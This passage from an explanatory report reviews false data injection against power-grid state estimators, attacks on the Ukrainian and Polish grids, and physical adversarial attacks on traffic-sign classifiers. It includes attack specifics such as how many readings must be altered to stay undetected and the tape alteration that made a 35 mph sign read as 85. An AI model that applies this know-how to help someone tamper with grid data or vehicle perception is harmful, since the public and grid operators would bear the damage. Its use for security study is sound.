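Early papers on false data injection used a linear model, but commercial estimators usually solve the nonlinear equations. It was therefore unclear how large an alteration could become before such an estimator raised an alarm or failed to converge. In 2010, Teixeira and colleagues tested this on commercial control-room software running a virtual network with 14 substations, 27 nodes and 40 branches. They wrote the false readings directly into the software's database, so the experiment tested the estimator and its alarms, but not how hard it would be for an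 attacker to get the readings there.

The software estimated the state by least squares and applied the largest normalized residual test. The simulated attacker used a cruder DC model that ignored the grid's current state, but knew which quantities the software treated as certain. For example, a node with no generators or customers must have a net supply of zero, so the software uses that value instead of a measurement.

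The researchers first calculated the security index of each meter, the smallest number of readings that must change together to hide a false one. About a third of the meters had an index of 3 or 4, and another third had an index between 6 and 10. The rest had an index that was either above 20 or infinite. An infinite index means that the fixed quantities ruled out any hidden change. Installing every possible meter would have raised the indices but would not have made any finite index infinite.

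The target was the reading for a line rated at 260 MW but carrying 14.8 MW. The reading's index was 7, meaning the attacker had to change seven readings, including the target. These came from five substations. Since one device usually collects all the readings at a substation, an attacker might have to compromise only five devices. To shift the target reading by 100 MW, the attacker had to change the other six by between 78 and 274 MW.

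When the researchers falsified the target reading alone, the software accepted errors of up to 20 MW. It detected and removed the false reading once the error exceeded 30 MW. The table shows what happened when they changed all seven readings together. A negative value means power flows in the opposite direction.

| Added to the target reading | False reading | Estimated flow | Bad-data alarms | Contingency warnings |
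|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 MW | −14.8 MW | −14.8 MW | 0 | 2 |
| 50 MW | 35.2 MW | 36.2 MW | 0 | 2 |
| 100 MW | 85.2 MW | 86.7 MW | 0 | 10 |
| 150 MW | 135.2 MW | 137.5 MW | 0 | 27 |
| 200 MW | 185.2 MW | No solution | – | – |

Adding 150 MW made a nearly idle line appear to carry more than half its rated power, in the wrong direction. The estimate was within 2.3 MW of the false reading, so the crudeness of the attacker's model made little difference. The estimator stopped converging somewhere between 150 and 200 MW.

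The jump in contingency warnings from 2 to 27 might also have made operators suspicious. But they might instead have believed the warnings and changed the dispatch to deal with a problem that didn't exist. Teixeira and colleagues emphasized this second possibility when they concluded that utilities should take such attacks seriously. No operators took part in the experiment, so it cannot show which response is more likely. A change of 50 MW produced no additional warnings.

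Teixeira and colleagues acknowledged that their attacker had a detailed network model and access to several substations, and that someone with those resources could probably do more damage in other ways. They also noted that a real line's capacity limits how large a false reading can be, and that an attacker's model may be out of date. However, they proved for the linear model that an attack stays consistent after a change elsewhere in the network, provided the change doesn't affect the flow readings the attacker falsifies. An attacker may therefore need an up-to-date model of only one area.

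The experiment is good evidence that consistent false data can pass the residual test in commercial software, even when the attacker's model is approximate. But it covered one target on one virtual network, so it does not show how large an alteration would be possible on other lines or grids.

### Later tests with software and hardware

Repeats of the 2010 experiment are hard to find. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) reported that most experiments still assumed the DC model and that most of the attack schemes it covered had not used commercial-level data. It called for more hardware-in-the-loop tests, which connect real control equipment to a simulator that calculates the grid's behaviour in real time.

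The simulated control room that Chu and colleagues built with two software companies in 2021 comes closest to being a successor to the 2010 experiment. The earlier experiment ended with the contingency warnings, while this one continued through to the dispatch of generators. Realistic dispatch rules prevented most of the predicted overloads. This is compatible with the 2010 result, which concerns what data the estimator accepts rather than how the grid responds.

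Other researchers have used physical equipment. *Investigating Man-in-the-Middle-based False Data Injection in a Smart Grid Laboratory Environment* (2021) describes a small distribution grid with a 630 kVA transformer, a battery, two solar inverters and 500 metres of cable, none of it simulated. The attacker sits between two devices and alters the messages they exchange. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had physical access to the edge of the network, so they studied only the later stages of an attack. Researchers can use such a laboratory to test how real devices respond to altered messages, but it is far smaller than the transmission grids in most studies of state estimation.

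*Attack-Resiliency Analytics for Wide-Area Control Systems in Smart Grids* (2026) uses a real-time simulator of a 39-node network with ten generators and a total load of 6,150 MW. Phasor measurement units at the generators send data to a wide-area control system using standard software and a standard protocol. False data arrive around the time of an 800 MW demand disturbance lasting about 3.3 seconds. The attacks target automatic control, where a false reading can affect equipment within seconds, so the results do not carry over directly to state estimation.

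### Ukraine, 2015 and 2016

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that the attackers operated circuit breakers remotely, using control software or remote administration tools. They also erased data on some of the companies' computers.

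*Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), by the security training institute SANS and the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, reached the same conclusion about the cause. Erasing the computers took away the operators' view of the network, but this only delayed recovery. Neither account mentions false meter readings.

The American team interviewed staff at six Ukrainian organizations but could not examine the technical evidence. The attack hit distribution companies, whereas state estimation is mainly used on transmission grids, so there may have been no estimator to attack.

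The second attack, on 17 December 2016, hit a transmission substation near Kyiv. According to CISA's *CrashOverride Malware* (2017), the malware could reportedly send valid commands to substation equipment, block communications, map the network, disable one type of protective relay and erase computers. CISA's list does not include falsifying meter readings.

One module of the malware came closer to false data injection. According to *CRASHOVERRIDE*, a report by the industrial security company Dragos, the module could send false status values so that operators would see open breakers as closed. Dragos based its description of this capability on another company's analysis and did not report that it had been used on the operators in Kyiv.

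Even if an attacker had falsified a breaker's position, that alone would usually not have made the false data consistent. The flow meters on the disconnected line would have read about zero, which would usually contradict a network model that showed the line as connected, unless the attacker falsified those readings too.

The attackers in 2016 also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect dangerous conditions. Dragos later argued that the power cut was meant to prepare for this more ambitious attack, which failed. The relay attack too would have worked by disabling devices, not by giving the control room a false picture of the grid.

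### Poland, 2025

On 29 December 2025, attackers struck at least 30 wind and solar farms in Poland and a plant that supplied heat to nearly half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, describes how the attackers damaged control equipment at the farms, which cut the farms' communication with the grid operators. The farms kept generating electricity and the national grid remained stable. According to the report, the grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped. At the heat plant, security software blocked a program designed to destroy data.

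For a state estimator, readings from the farms would have been visibly missing, not false.

On the same day, attackers targeted a smaller heat and power plant serving about 50,000 residents. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* says the attackers stopped the controllers of a steam turbine and a water-treatment system. Staff responded quickly, and customers did not lose heat or electricity. Again the attackers disabled equipment, and the analysis does not describe any falsified readings.

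None of these official and industry accounts describes an attack that misled a state estimator. There appears to be no publicly documented case of consistent false data in a working power grid.

The incidents show that attackers can gain the kind of access that false data injection requires. In Ukraine, they seem to have entered the companies' networks more than six months before the power cut. At the larger Polish plant, the first suspicious activity dated from March 2025 and included a search for industrial control systems. With that access, the attackers opened breakers or destroyed equipment, which fits Teixeira and colleagues' remark that a well-placed attacker has more damaging options than false data injection. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) calls the Polish campaign purely destructive. An attacker who wanted to profit from electricity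 prices would have more reason to keep the grid running and stay unnoticed.

### Two related cases

False sensor readings have helped hide sabotage outside the power grid. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), the security researcher Ralph Langner explained that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor values and replayed them in a loop during the attack. The replayed values agreed with one another because they had once been genuine. This replay attack targeted a plant's control and monitoring system, not a state estimator, but it shows that at least one real attacker has falsified sensor readings.

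The other case, the blackout of 14 August 2003, was an accident that affected about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. According to the two governments' final report, published in 2004, the state estimator at the regional coordinator in the American Midwest was not working for most of that afternoon. It had the wrong status for a line that was out of service, so its solution did not fit the readings. An analyst corrected the mistake but forgot to switch the automatic calculation back on. The failed estimator was one of several problems that kept staff from recognizing the danger. Unlike a successful false data injection, the original error was visible in the mismatch between model and readings. The case is therefore evidence that control rooms depend on their estimators, but not that attackers can deceive them.

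### Adversarial examples in front of a camera

Researchers have tested adversarial examples in the physical world more often than they have tested false data on grid equipment. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered images, photographed them with a phone and found that many still fooled a classifier. Lu and colleagues argued in 2017 that this mostly would not work on road signs, which a car sees from changing distances and angles. The altered signs they tested fooled a detector only from some positions.

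Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues got a different result in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018). They designed black and white stickers to fool an image classifier from many viewpoints and put them on a real stop sign. The classifier misread the sign as a speed limit sign in every laboratory picture and in 84.8 per cent of video frames taken from a moving car. But the researchers had trained this classifier themselves, and it was not controlling a car. It labelled pictures already cropped to the sign, so it did not have to find the sign in a street scene.

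Tests on commercial products followed. In 2019, Tencent's Keen Security Lab reported that a few small stickers on the road could make a Tesla's driver-assistance system steer towards the wrong lane. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee used a strip of tape to lengthen the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign. The camera in two 2016 Tesla models read the sign as 85 mph, and the cruise control began to speed up. A newer version of the camera did not misread the sign. The McAfee team had started with computer-generated patterns, but the successful alteration was simple enough to make by hand.

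Wang and colleagues ran a broader test of published attacks on commercial systems in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2025). Some attacks worked every time against a particular function of one system, but success rates across the systems were much lower than the original papers suggested. One likely reason was that many commercial systems remember a sign after detecting it. To hide a sign from these systems, an attacker has to keep the car from recognizing it throughout the approach, so fooling the classifier in most frames may not be enough.

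As in the Texas simulations, another part of the system, designed for ordinary reliability, often prevented the expected result. In both fields, testing one algorithm alone can therefore overstate an attack's effect on the whole system.

### Use outside research

Attackers have used adversarial examples outside research, if the term covers any altered input that a trained model misjudges. Spammers have long changed words to get past learned filters. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese et al., 2023) examined phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector based on machine learning. The attackers had used simple methods, such as blurring or cropping a company's logo. The paper found no real attacker who had calculated an alteration from a classifier's gradients.

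MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In one case, two people in China deceived a tax office's face-recognition check from 2018 onwards and collected about 77 million dollars with fraudulent invoices. They fed prepared videos of faces into the system in place of live camera pictures. Like the phone thief in Gilmer and colleagues' example, they could choose the whole input and did not need to make a small, unnoticeable change.

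The public record contains good evidence that people deceive classifiers for gain, mostly with crude methods, but no known case of anyone deceiving a state estimator, whether with crude false data or with sophisticated, consistent false data. Access may explain part of the difference. Anyone can send an email or publish a web page, and senders can often find out whether a message got through. An attacker on a grid has to compromise protected equipment and may never learn how the control room responded.

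The survey of practitioners by Grosse and colleagues, described earlier, showed what attackers could do but not how often they do it. For *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organizations, 25 of which said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems. Such organizations may also fail to recognize an attack, so a lack of reports from them is weaker evidence that no attacks occurred.

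### What missing reports can establish

A lack of reports is strong evidence against an attack only if victims would probably have noticed and reported one. As an invented example, suppose an analyst estimates a 10 per cent chance that a certain kind of attack has occurred. If victims would notice and report it 90 per cent of the time, the absence of any report lowers that chance to about 1 per cent. If they would report it only 5 per cent of the time, the chance is still about 9.5 per cent. Consistent false data resemble the second case because the attack succeeds by looking normal.

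Checking old records with the same test would not help, because false readings that agreed with one another at the time still agree in the archive. Investigators would need other evidence, such as network logs, values stored in the meters or readings from separate meters used for billing. Attackers can destroy some of this evidence, and staff can accidentally erase more.

At the smaller Polish plant, operators at first blamed a contractor for a stopped turbine because maintenance was under way, and they reported the event for information only. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the others that day. The investigation took more than three months. The attackers had damaged the device they had used to enter the plant's network, and staff deleted the controllers' logs when they restored the equipment. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden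 for months* reports that investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its logs after a reset. A wrong state estimate that stops no equipment would be even easier to overlook than the stopped turbine.

CERT Polska concluded that companies should report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks. The Record points out that European Union rules require much less. Under a wider reporting rule, a lack of reports would be better evidence that no attacks had occurred, though the rule would not cover an attack that caused no noticeable failure.

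The lack of reported attacks is much better evidence against attacks with large physical effects than against attacks that shift prices slightly or remove a safety margin without causing an outage, as in the Texas simulations. A major blackout leads to an investigation, and protective equipment keeps its own records. If consistent false data had caused a major blackout, investigators would have had a reasonable chance of finding out. The lack of reports does not suggest that the subtler attacks are common, since there would also be no reports if nobody had ever tried one.

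The chance of discovering an attack on a classifier depends on what the classifier is used for. People notice spam in their inboxes, but a malicious file that gets past a detector may go unnoticed until it does damage. Even when staff find the mistake, they may record it as an ordinary error, because classifiers also make mistakes when nobody is trying to deceive them.
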